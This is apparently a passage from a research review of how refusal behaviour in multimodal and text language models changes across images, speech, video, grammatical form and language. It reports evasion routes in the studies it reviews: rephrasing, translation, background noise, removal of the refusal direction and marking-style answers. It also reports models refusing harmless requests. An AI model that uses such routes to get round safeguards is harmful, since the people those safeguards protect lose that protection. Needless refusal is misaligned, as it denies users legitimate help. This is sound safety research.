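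ReGap seems to do even better on ordinary tasks, where accuracy rose slightly in eight of nine comparisons and fell by less than a point in the other. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 34.8% on OmniBench and from 66.0% to 66.8% on MMAU. However, ReGap is designed to give harmless inputs the weaker setting. For recordings with text, that setting was −0.10 in this model, which adds drift instead of removing it. The MMAU result is therefore weak evidence of what removing drift would do to harmless inputs.

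The trial correction is a fairer test because it is the same for every input. Across three models and three kinds of input, the change it produced in the refusal score separated harmful from harmless inputs with 92% to 100% accuracy. All nine cut-offs were below zero, and at least 97% of the harmless inputs fell below them. The trial correction therefore reduced the refusal score for nearly all harmless inputs, which a uniform push towards refusal could not have done. Because the cut-offs were negative, some harmful inputs could also be classified as harmful without moving towards refusal.

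The harmless inputs in that test came from a general instruction dataset, so they probably differed from the harmful ones in subject as well as in harm. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test by using BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-7B already failed to answer about 14% of the dataset's harmless prompts. Their adaptive method, which trains small additional networks to set the steering strength, raised safe handling of spoken harmful prompts from 81.7% to 96.7%, but it reduced normal answers to spoken harmless prompts from 86.0% to 76.0%.

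Tests on easy, harmless inputs can also miss damage to a model's ability to work with pictures. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe pictures, but its accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models kept their accuracy.

A subtler version of the objection accepts that the gains are selective, but holds that the models may already have a weak signal separating harmful inputs from harmless ones, and that steering only lowers the threshold at which this signal leads to refusal. Selective gains cannot rule this out, and it may well be what happens under weak steering. But it would still mean that the harmful pictures and recordings had produced a usable signal inside the model, though one too weak to trigger a refusal on its own.

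## Is the loss special to safety, or to images and sound?

A model that refuses less often when a request comes as an image may also do worse at arithmetic when the problem comes as an image. If it does, the lost refusals are weaker evidence about its safety training. If its refusals also vary with the wording of typed requests, the image encoder cannot be the only cause.

### The same questions as text and as pictures

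van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as a mixture with one part typed and the other shown. Their benchmark, REST, combines general knowledge questions from MMLU, school science from ARC, grade-school mathematics from GSM-Symbolic, and newly generated systems of equations that no model could have seen in training. Each model also had to transcribe every picture. The main results count only the questions whose letters and digits the model copied perfectly, so misreading can explain little of what follows.

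The consistency score is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all three forms. Scores ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. The lowest scores are partly due to weak models. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick the same one all three times about 6% of the time (4 × (1/4)³), and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny answered only 29.5% of the MMLU questions correctly even when they were given as text.

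The table gives accuracy on two of the tests and consistency averaged over all four, in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, picture | MMLU, text | MMLU, picture | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.5 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 31.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 79.4 | 50.5 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 64.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 91.2 | 93.0 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 78.4 |
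| GPT-5-mini | 95.1 | 94.1 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 29 points on mathematics but only 3 on MMLU. On the new equations, it did better with pictures than with text (49.3% against 42.7%). A model's loss therefore depends on the task, so a loss measured on one task can't be applied to all the others.

A model can also be about equally accurate on two forms of input while answering many individual questions differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.0% of the equations as text and 48.7% as pictures, but gave the same answer in all three forms to only 24.7%. It must have failed in another form on at least 48% of the equations it solved as text. Refusal rates can likewise stay the same across forms while the model refuses different requests.

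### Able to read and able to calculate

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing seven models on typed questions and on pictures of them. In one condition, the model first transcribed the picture, then received its own transcript as a new typed question. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with typed questions, 30.7% with pictures and 94.8% with its own transcripts, so it could both read the pictures and do the arithmetic.

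The researchers classified more than 4,000 errors and concluded that pictures made the models reason less. Answers to pictures were 5 to 19 times shorter than answers to text and left out the intermediate steps. Training a model on its own reasoning from text inputs, paired with the pictures, closed the gap between pictures and text.

Qwen3-VL-8B's 63-point fall doesn't prove that it didn't understand arithmetic. Premise 4 depends on the same mistaken inference about harm, that a failure in a new form shows a lack of understanding. The parallel is limited because a refusal needs only a few words, not the many written steps a sum can need. Shorter answers therefore cannot directly explain lost refusals in a model that doesn't reason before it answers.

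The general loss also depends heavily on what the pictures look like. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% of questions about scientific papers correctly when it received the text and 77.3% when it received pictures of the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pages resemble the documents in the models' training data. They also found that changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst, whereas van Sprang and colleagues found almost no effect of font. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that they measured accuracy instead of consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues reported accuracy by font as well. It may matter more that van Sprang and colleagues excluded pictures that a model failed to transcribe, since that would remove the least legible ones.

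Ordinary accuracy also falls when a question is part text and part picture. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one concept in a typed question with a picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more concepts lowered it by about 20 points. Refusals of divided requests fell by about 15 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The models and tasks differ, so the similar drops don't prove a common cause, but they make it harder to attribute the lost refusals to safety training alone.

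However, combining information cannot explain every loss. *RedVox* (2026) added silence or noise to typed harmful requests and found that the open models it tested gave more controversial or unsafe answers, with an increase of up to 20% for Voxtral. The models did not need to combine any information from the sound with the text. This confirms in newer models the effect that silence had on Qwen-Audio.

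### Subtracting the general loss

To isolate what is special to refusal, one can subtract the loss on an ordinary task from the loss of refusals in the same model:

excess loss = (R_text − R_new) − (A_text − A_new)

If the refusal rate on harmful requests (R) falls from 90% to 60% and accuracy on the ordinary task (A) falls from 80% to 65%, the excess drop in refusals is 30 − 15 = 15 points. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

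REST contains no harmful requests, so it cannot supply the refusal half of the formula. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measured both halves on the same models, using AdvBench and several ordinary tests, each as text and as speech. In the table, refusals and science accuracy are percentages. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to ordinary open-ended requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The last row is a speech recogniser followed by Llama 3.1 8B.

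| Model | Refusals, typed | Refusals, spoken | Open requests, typed | Open requests, spoken | Science, typed | Science, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 | 4.68 | 3.67 | 76.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 | 4.11 | 3.74 | 67.9 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.4 | 4.39 | 3.70 | 79.3 | 27.5 |
| VITA | 95.2 | 26.7 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 83.1 | 29.0 |
| Pipeline | 96.5 | 98.1 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 72.5 | 81.5 |

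LLaMA-Omni's refusal rate fell by 87.1 points and its score on the science questions fell by 51.9, so it lost about 35 points more on refusals than on science. DiVA's refusal rate barely fell, but its science score dropped by 51.2 points, so it lost about 50 points less on refusals than on science.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that understands nothing still scores about 25%, and LLaMA-Omni ended up barely above that. Counting only points above 25%, it lost 95% of its ability to answer science questions and 88% of its refusals, which turns the 35-point excess into a deficit. The choice of ordinary task matters just as much. On a second multiple-choice test, covering general knowledge, LLaMA-Omni lost 33.1 points, which would raise the excess to 54.

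The spoken science questions were also longer than the harmful instructions, averaging 19 seconds compared with about 5, so a model might follow the short recordings and lose track of the long ones. The open-ended requests are a closer match, since they lasted about 7 seconds and also used a synthetic voice. On these spoken requests, DiVA, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni scored almost the same as each other, between 3.67 and 3.74, but they refused 98%, 97% and 11% of the spoken harmful instructions.

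That comparison requires no subtraction, and it is the best evidence here that a general weakness with speech does not determine how much a model's refusals decline. LLaMA-Omni followed ordinary spoken requests as well as DiVA did but refused hardly any harmful ones. It could still refuse, since it refused 98.5% of the typed instructions. DiVA did not refuse spoken requests indiscriminately, because a model that refused everything could not have scored 3.67 on ordinary requests.

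Chen and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, so some of the LLaMA-Omni answers they didn't count as refusals may have been harmless. The measured loss of refusals also depends on the test, even for a single model. Their result for Qwen2-Audio differs from the large loss in the earlier test of speech models, which used different questions, a typed prompt and five attempts.

These models date from 2024. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared matched text and speech inputs in more recent models and found that they refused harmful requests about as often in both. With speech, they were often less fair and worse at protecting secrets such as account numbers. So refusal carried over to speech better than some other behaviours that developers train for safety.

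In another part of the benchmark, the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk, as when a child asks how to change a ceiling light bulb. When asked, the strongest models could usually tell that the speaker was a child, and they adapted their answer when told so in text. But when they only heard the child's voice, they often answered as they would answer an adult. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B was able both to read a sum and to solve it, but didn't solve it from the picture. Models can evidently fail to use what they perceive even on tasks unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

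### What a refusal gap proves about the model's activations

In the REST study, open models with more similar activations for a picture and the matching word also gave more consistent answers. This is a correlation across a small number of models, and van Sprang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity causes the consistency. The link is firmer in one direction, because a theorem shows that a model can answer two inputs differently only if it represents them differently.

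Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states how different. For two probability distributions P and Q and any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(δ/2)

where δ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, the measure that Qi and colleagues used to compare two models' predictions, with natural logarithms. Here P describes the activations that harmful requests produce when typed, and Q describes those that the same requests produce as pictures. The event A is a refusal. The later layers process both kinds of activation with the same weights, and processing cannot increase the divergence, so the bound also covers the answers.

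Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of requests when they are typed and 30% when they are shown as pictures. The gap is 0.60, so √(δ/2) must be at least 0.60 and δ at least 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. For a gap of 0.10, the minimum δ is 0.02.

This proves little more than that the model represented the two sets of inputs differently. The difference could arise in the encoder, the projector or a layer of the backbone, and modality drift is one form it could take. The inequality also sets no upper limit on δ. Activations for text and pictures can differ greatly in ways that don't affect refusal, so a model that keeps every refusal may have a larger δ than one that loses most of them. And because the theorem holds for any event, it applies to arithmetic errors as much as to missing refusals, so it cannot be used to distinguish shallow safety training from a general difficulty with pictures.

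### Changing only the sentence form

A different comparison keeps every request as typed text and varies the wording. If refusals still change, neither encoder nor projector can be responsible.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms that kept its meaning. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each ten attempts per request, and counted a failure if any attempt produced harmful help. Every model failed more often on at least one other form than on commands. From commands to the model's weakest form, the failure rate rose by 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B, the least affected model, and by 71 points for Apertus 8B, the most affected.

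Counting the worst of ten attempts in the worst of eight forms overstates what an ordinary user would see. With one attempt per request, the rise in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, was 24 points instead of 60, which is still large for a difference in grammar.

The researchers then tested whether the models had stopped recognising the harm. They trained a probe on commands alone and applied it to the other forms. The harmless examples covered similar topics to the harmful ones, so the probe couldn't rely on topic alone. Its accuracy stayed near 70% throughout. That is only a modest signal, since guessing would give 50%, but it didn't weaken even where harmful answers had become much more common.

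### A feature for commands

To find what had changed, Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that each ideally represent one recognisable property of the input. In Gemma 2 2B, they found an early feature that activates on commands. When they strengthened this feature while the model processed the harmful requests in other forms that it had previously answered, the model refused every one. Strengthening random features by the same amount produced refusals in only 18% of cases.

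On harmless requests that sound dangerous, strengthening the command feature turned about half to two thirds of the answers into refusals. Weakening it had much less effect, and the model still refused most harmful commands. The researchers found no evidence that phrasing everyday requests as commands causes refusals. They describe the mechanism as a soft "and", in which harmful content and command phrasing both push the model towards refusal.

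They call the form "necessary" for refusal in their conclusion, but their own figures indicate that it contributes to refusal without being necessary. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave harmful help with at most 24 of the 100 requests in each form, so it withheld such help from at least 76 even when the requests were not commands.

The habit may come from training data. In the data used to train three open model families, 59% to 87% of the English prompts ended in a command and the rest in a question. To test the link, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of safety data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received harmful help in at least one of ten attempts.

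| Safety examples in training | Commands | Form with the most harmful help after command-only training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 90 |
| Commands only | 0 | 85 |
| Mixed forms | 23 | 8 |

When the safety examples were phrased only as commands, the model learned to refuse harmful commands but few harmful requests phrased in other ways. Using a mix of phrasings largely fixed this, although the rate of harmful responses to commands rose to 23%. The researchers suggest this was partly because the mix contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands.

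The top row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because the gap between the two forms was already 52 points with no safety examples. Command-only training widened the gap to 85 points, so by subtraction that training accounts for 33 of them. Some sentence forms apparently draw out more harmful answers for reasons largely unrelated to refusal training. As with speech, the subtraction is rough, because harmful help with commands could not fall below zero.

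This study supports the surface-feature claim better than anything in the tests of images and speech, because changing a feature tied to grammar changed the refusals while the input was still typed text and the signal of harm stayed about as strong. The study also counts against the stronger claim that refusal ignores harm, since the researchers found no sign that the form of a command alone makes a model refuse an everyday request.

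### Changing the language

Translation changes almost every word of a request but keeps its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English test prompts into 13 other languages. Three open models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the prompts in English. In most of the other languages, compliance was higher but still under 25%. In one language with little training data, it was 57% to 83%.

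They computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while the models read prompts in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well on the remaining languages, often raising compliance to 90% or more. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but helped less in the language where the models had hardly refused to begin with.

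A refusal mechanism that depended on particular English words could not behave like this. The models seem to translate requests in many languages into a common internal form before they refuse, much as whole pictures and recordings reached a refusal direction close to the one for typed requests. However, the developers may have included refusals in several languages in the training data. The result shows that the languages share a refusal mechanism, but it doesn't show that the models extended English refusals to other languages without training examples in those languages.

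To explain why refusals still fail more often outside English, the researchers measured how well the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from prompts of its own kind and b its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the two kinds form distinct groups and near 0 when they overlap. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. The researchers conclude that weak separation leaves the refusal signal too faint.

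The scores support this only in part. Llama complied with 3.5% of the German prompts despite German's low score. The language in which it complied with 83% had a score of 0.32, the second highest of the five measured. The researchers attribute this to harmful prompts that lie close together but also close to the harmless ones. The score is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model refuses in a given language.

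### Refusing harmless requests

If refusal depends partly on wording, models should also refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. They do, as when a model declines to explain how to "kill" a stuck computer process. An explanation of why models stop refusing harmful requests given as images or speech also has to account for these refusals of harmless ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the error to the training examples. A harmful training request also contains harmless material, such as a polite opening or a mention of making a video, which can also become a cue for refusal, or what the researchers call a refusal trigger. To isolate these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request and keep the rest.

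They tested a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training, which refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After they trained it on refusals alongside ordinary data, it refused 71.4%. They then paraphrased the rewrites to resemble the training requests less and less, and the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and finally 45.4%. We would expect this decline if the model refuses requests because they resemble its training examples. But the rewrites became less similar in both wording and subject, so the test doesn't show which one mattered.

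Trained on refusals and standard instruction data, the same model refused 95.8% of the school mathematics problems in one test set. When the researchers replaced the roughly 22,000 standard examples with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, it refused only 1.0%. The small, targeted set therefore prevented far more needless refusals than the large, unrelated one, but it also made the model less safe. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered without refusing rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

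The requests in the training data matter, and so do the answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated each training refusal into its stock opening, such as an apology, and the explanation that follows. They trained base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, and varied only the form of the refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with.

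| Refusals in the training data | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmless but dangerous-sounding (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock opening only | 3 | 48 |
| Stock opening and explanation | 2 | 39 |
| Explanation only | 2 | 71 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4 | 80 |

All four models refused nearly every harmful request, so a test with only harmful requests would have rated them about equal. But they differed greatly in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Kim and Kim argue that opening every refusal with the same few words encourages the model to link refusal to superficial cues. An explanation that names the harmful act encourages the model to attend to what the prompt asks for. Reliance on superficial cues therefore comes partly from how developers write the training data, and they can reduce it.

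### Harmless speech that sounds harmful

Over-refusal also occurs with speech. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines sentences that sound harmful on their own, read by a synthetic voice, with background sounds that make them harmless, such as the sounds of an emergency response. In a sample, human annotators judged 92% of the sentences harmful alone and 95% harmless with the background. Twelve models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless combinations. Every model refused less often when the researchers added a written description of the background, so the models had not made full use of the background audio.

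One can also work out how often the models refused the same sentences without any background, because the benchmark's combined score depends only on the two refusal rates. For GPT-Audio, the score implies a refusal rate of about 42% for the sentences alone, compared with 43% for the harmless combinations. Adding a background that removed the harm therefore made almost no difference to how often the model refused.

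Qwen2-Audio appears to do much better, with about 83% for the sentences alone and 18% for the combinations. But silence and noise alone can weaken refusals in some audio models, and the benchmark doesn't test irrelevant background noise. Qwen2-Audio may have understood the scene, or the extra sound may have disrupted its refusals.

### A lower threshold or a weaker distinction?

Lowering a model's threshold for refusal makes it answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. When the same model refuses a harmless request about a computer process but answers a plainly harmful one in an unusual form, its refusals must depend on something besides the degree of harm.

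The figures for Gemma 2 2B suggest that when it answers more harmful requests, it also refuses fewer harmless ones. When the requests were commands, it answered none of the 100 harmful ones and refused 25 of the 100 harmless ones that sounded dangerous. In the form where it was most lenient, it answered 24 harmful requests and refused 8 harmless ones. If every harmful request it did not answer counts as a refusal, its refusal rate was 75 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones when they were commands, and 68 points higher in the lenient form. Across all eight forms, this difference stayed between 66 and 82 points.

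The sentence form therefore moved both refusal rates in the same direction and left the model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of request largely intact. One simple description is that the model adds a signal of harm to a smaller signal from the wording and refuses when the total passes a threshold. A harmful request with unfamiliar wording can then fall just below the threshold, and a harmless one with familiar wording can rise above it.

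A change of modality could act in the same way, by adding or removing a fixed amount of the refusal signal. It could also weaken the signal of harm, which would bring the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests closer together. To tell these apart, researchers need to test harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones, both as text and in the new modality. A benchmark of only harmful requests would show the same fall in refusals either way.

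## Does safety training carry over to forms it did not cover?

In a training experiment, researchers choose the safety examples and then test the model on forms of input those examples left out. Training a model to refuse harmful pictures should barely change how it responds to recordings if refusals are tied to form, but it should make the model refuse harmful recordings too if both forms lead to the same representation of harm. Klerings and colleagues trained a model to refuse only harmful commands and found that refusals can fail to spread within text.

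Refusals could spread to images and speech even if the model has no shared representation of harm. The model may refuse more of everything, or it may have learned to react to dangerous topics, which can appear in pictures and recordings as well as in text.

### From pictures to sound and video

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on two image-safety datasets as a comparison for ReGap, their repair method that requires no training. Each run made one pass through 1,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights. VLGuard pairs image-and-text requests with safe answers for supervised fine-tuning, while SPA-VL uses the same kind of request for preference training. Neither dataset includes sound or video. The table shows unsafe compliance in per cent. AudioJailBench is a separate test of spoken requests, and the other rows come from Omni-SafetyBench.

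| Input | Before training | After VLGuard | After SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1 | 34.1 | 63.2 |
| Audio | 56.6 | 37.4 | 45.8 |
| Audio with text | 48.8 | 21.0 | 35.2 |
| Text, sound and vision | 43.0 | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| Video | 65.6 | 72.8 | 88.6 |
| AudioJailBench | 49.6 | 20.8 | 31.8 |

VLGuard training clearly reduced unsafe compliance with audio requests as well as image requests. Relative to the rates before training, unsafe compliance fell by 58% for images, 34% for audio, 57% for audio with text and 58% on AudioJailBench. The model's accuracy on the audio questions in MMAU fell only from 66.0% to 64.0%, so it had not simply begun to refuse anything with sound in it. The improvement on audio is hard to explain if refusals learned from pictures apply only to pictures. However, every VLGuard example also contains typed text, and the improvement may have come from training on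 the text. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the model refused typed requests after training, which would have helped to settle this.

On video, however, unsafe compliance rose by 7 points after VLGuard training and by 23 after SPA-VL training. Part of the larger rise may come from how Guo and colleagues score answers. They count only plain refusals as safe, but SPA-VL trains models to prefer harmless, informative answers over plain refusals. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because they scored image and audio answers the same way, and SPA-VL training lowered unsafe compliance on both.

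Misunderstood videos may matter more, since open models understood few of the videos in earlier tests by Pan and colleagues. Guo and colleagues say they excluded misunderstood requests, but all 11 of their video rates are multiples of 0.2%, which is what they would get by dividing by the full sample of 500. If they did, an answer that only described the video probably counted as unsafe. Training that made the model describe videos more readily would then raise the unsafe rate, even if the model gave no harmful help.

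Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training depends on good data for every modality and combination of modalities. They describe the benefit as less stable for audio with text than for some audio-only inputs, although VLGuard training reduced unsafe compliance more for audio with text. Their figures fit a partly shared mechanism better than a separate one for each modality. The figures come from one small model that was poor at refusing to begin with, so they are weak evidence about how far safety training carries over in models that already refuse most typed requests.

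### Safety training on text alone

Most safety data is text, so developers would save a lot of work if training on it also taught models to refuse harmful requests made through images and speech. Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether it does.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested vision-language models on 20,531 toxic images and on generated captions of the same images. The models rejected the toxic captions about as reliably as the language models they were built on, so adding vision had not removed their safety training. That training did not extend to images, though, and the models rejected very few of them.

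In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues used text to train vision-language models that could already process images. They used unlearning, a method that makes a model less likely to produce harmful content. On six datasets, it reduced unsafe compliance to less than 8%, and in some cases to nearly 2%, for both text attacks and attacks that combined text with images.

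The two results can both be right. In the first study, developers had trained the language models for safety before attaching an encoder, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues trained the combined system. Unlearning also targets the harmful answer, so the form of the request may matter less than when a model learns which requests to refuse. And the attacks with pictures still contained text, which the training had covered.

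More recent work has not settled the question. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists training on a single modality, such as unlearning on text, among the less resource-intensive safety strategies. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compared training on images, on text and on a mixture, and found that images worked best in every model. The paper concludes that safety does not transfer between modalities, because training on text leaves the visual pathway unchanged. That explanation is too simple, since steering also leaves the visual pathway unchanged, yet it restored refusals of pictures. The training sets also differed in content as well as modality. The image training exposed models to threatening content to make them more cautious, while the mixture added explicit refusals.

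For speech, *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) found that full safety fine-tuning improved audio models only slightly, and made them less safe when the input was text alone or audio alone. The paper attributes this partly to text-based datasets, which don't cover all the ways these models can receive a request.

Training on typed questions can even make one model safer on spoken requests and another less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) trained two models on the same harmless questions, either typed or spoken, and then tested them with spoken harmful requests. Before this training, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful help with 7.7% of the AdvBench requests. After training with a quarter of the training data, that rate fell to 2.1% if the questions were typed and rose to 20.2% if they were spoken. Typed questions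 weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's safety more on average than spoken ones did.

The researchers attribute the difference to the projectors. Audio Flamingo 3's projector places sound far from the region where the backbone learned to refuse text, so training on sound weakens its refusals more. Qwen2.5-Omni's projector places sound closer to that region, and training on text disrupts the refusals that text and speech share. If this is right, how well refusals carry over from text to speech depends partly on how the developer connected the encoder, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

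Recognition of harm seems to carry over more easily, at least from multimodal data to text. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) presents guard models, which run alongside another system and label content as safe or unsafe. The largest averaged 83.7% on four text-only tasks, although its safety training included no text-only examples. This was 1.2 points higher than the best guard built specifically for text. But the guard was built on Qwen3-VL, which already understood text well, so this is an easier test than transfer from text to images.

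### Refusing in words but marking the picture

Many vision-language models can answer a question by marking a point or drawing a box on a picture. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, used this ability to vary the form of the answer while keeping the picture and question the same. Their 15,401 harmful matched pairs cover direct harm, social bias and physical dangers around robots. In the bias set, the model can identify a person only by relying on a stereotype.

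All five models refused less often when asked for a mark, in every domain. On average, refusals fell from 62.9% to 19.4% for direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% for bias and from 43.8% to 12.7% for robot safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rates overall, but its rate for robot safety still fell from 86.0% to 39.6%.

The encoder cannot explain these losses, because it receives the same picture both times. A failure to notice the harm does not explain all of them either. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the bias domain, the reasoning favored refusal on 64.5% of requests, but the final answers marked someone in over 99% of cases.

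A box also leaves no obvious way to refuse, so the researchers told four of the models that they could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates. Claude's refusal rate in the robot domain rose to 73.2%, which suggests that the format was part of the reason it had failed to refuse. But Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate in the bias domain fell slightly, from 15.0% to 11.8%.

Shayegani and colleagues then trained only the backbone of two of the models. The main run for Qwen3-VL-8B used just 120 refusals, 100 of them to marking requests. It also used 1,400 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, paired with the model's own correct answers, and 1,548 ordinary marking tasks. Across both models and two styles of refusal, the refusal rate on marking requests rose by 77 to 95 points for direct harm and bias, and by 64 to 85 points for robot safety, which the training data left out.

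The safety training therefore carried over to new kinds of harm, though unevenly. After the main run, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.2% of the marking requests in the robot domain that endangered people, but only 59.0% of those that endangered the robot and 64.0% of those that endangered property. The refusal rate in the robot domain also depended on the training examples. It was 82.9% after training on direct harm alone, compared with 25.6% after training on bias alone.

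To test whether refusals carry over from one form of answer to another, the researchers trained more copies of Qwen3-VL-8B with safety examples in only one form. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The last column shows results on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous and all call for a written answer.

| Safety examples | Direct harm, written | Direct harm, marked | Robot safety, written | Robot safety, marked | Harmless requests |
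|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 9.7 | 45.7 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 92.9 | 96.5 | 79.9 | 68.9 | 24.7 |
| Written only | 86.5 | 1.8 | 63.4 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| Marked only | 95.6 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 55.0 |

Refusals learned in written form did not carry over to marking at all. This supports the claim that refusal training covers only the forms it includes, but the written-only run had just 20 refusals. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise written refusals, so the small number cannot be the only reason. A more serious problem is that the run also included the 1,548 ordinary marking tasks, in which the model always had to supply a mark. Those tasks may have taught it to comply with every marking request and cancelled out whatever carried over from the 20 refusals.

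In the other direction, refusals of marking requests seem to have spread to written answers, but a lower threshold for refusal could account for much of this apparent transfer. The marked-only copy's refusals of harmless requests rose by 40 points, about as much as its written refusals for robot safety.

Another run, which trained the model on 300 refusals of marking requests and 1,000 harmless questions that called for written answers, gives better evidence. Written refusals in the robot domain rose from 45.7% to 88.4%, while refusals on MOSSBench rose only to 27.0%. The model had evidently learned from the marking examples to refuse selectively, and could do so in ordinary conversation. Each training refusal also stated in words why the request was unacceptable, which may have helped.

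Over-refusal was low on the study's own harmless requests, which closely resemble the training data, with no refusal rate above 5.3%. On MOSSBench, a harder test, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals in the main run rose by 9 percentage points on harmless requests and 11 on the harmful ones paired with them, so the model became more cautious but hardly better at telling the two apart. VisionReasoner-7B improved more at telling them apart, with refusals rising by 11 points on harmless requests and 32 on harmful ones.

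These experiments change the form of the answer, so they are only an analogy for spoken requests, but they show that refusals can be both narrow and easy to extend. About a hundred examples changed the model's response to a whole class of requests, including ones involving harms missing from the training data. That would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what made those requests harmful.

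### Do reasons carry further than refusals?

Kim and Kim argue that explanations draw a model's attention to what a request asks for. If so, a model that learns to work out the harm before it answers might also do this for requests in forms it never saw in training. Deliberative Alignment (Guan et al., 2024) takes this approach by having a model reason from written safety rules before it responds.

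*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training the base versions of three text models. One taught safe answers alone, another taught reasons followed by an answer, and the third used preference pairs. The harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and most of those in StrongREJECT are reworded or disguised. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Harmful help, WildJailbreak | Harmful help, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
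|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons and answers | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference pairs | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Safe answers | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasons and answers | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference pairs | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Safe answers | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasons and answers | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
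| Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Adding reasons reduced needless refusals in every model, almost to zero in Gemma. This agrees with Kim and Kim's results. Adding reasons also greatly reduced harmful help on StrongREJECT in Llama and Gemma. But on WildJailbreak, which Nguyen and colleagues use to test unfamiliar attacks, it made a difference of less than 6 points in Llama and Gemma and none in Qwen3.

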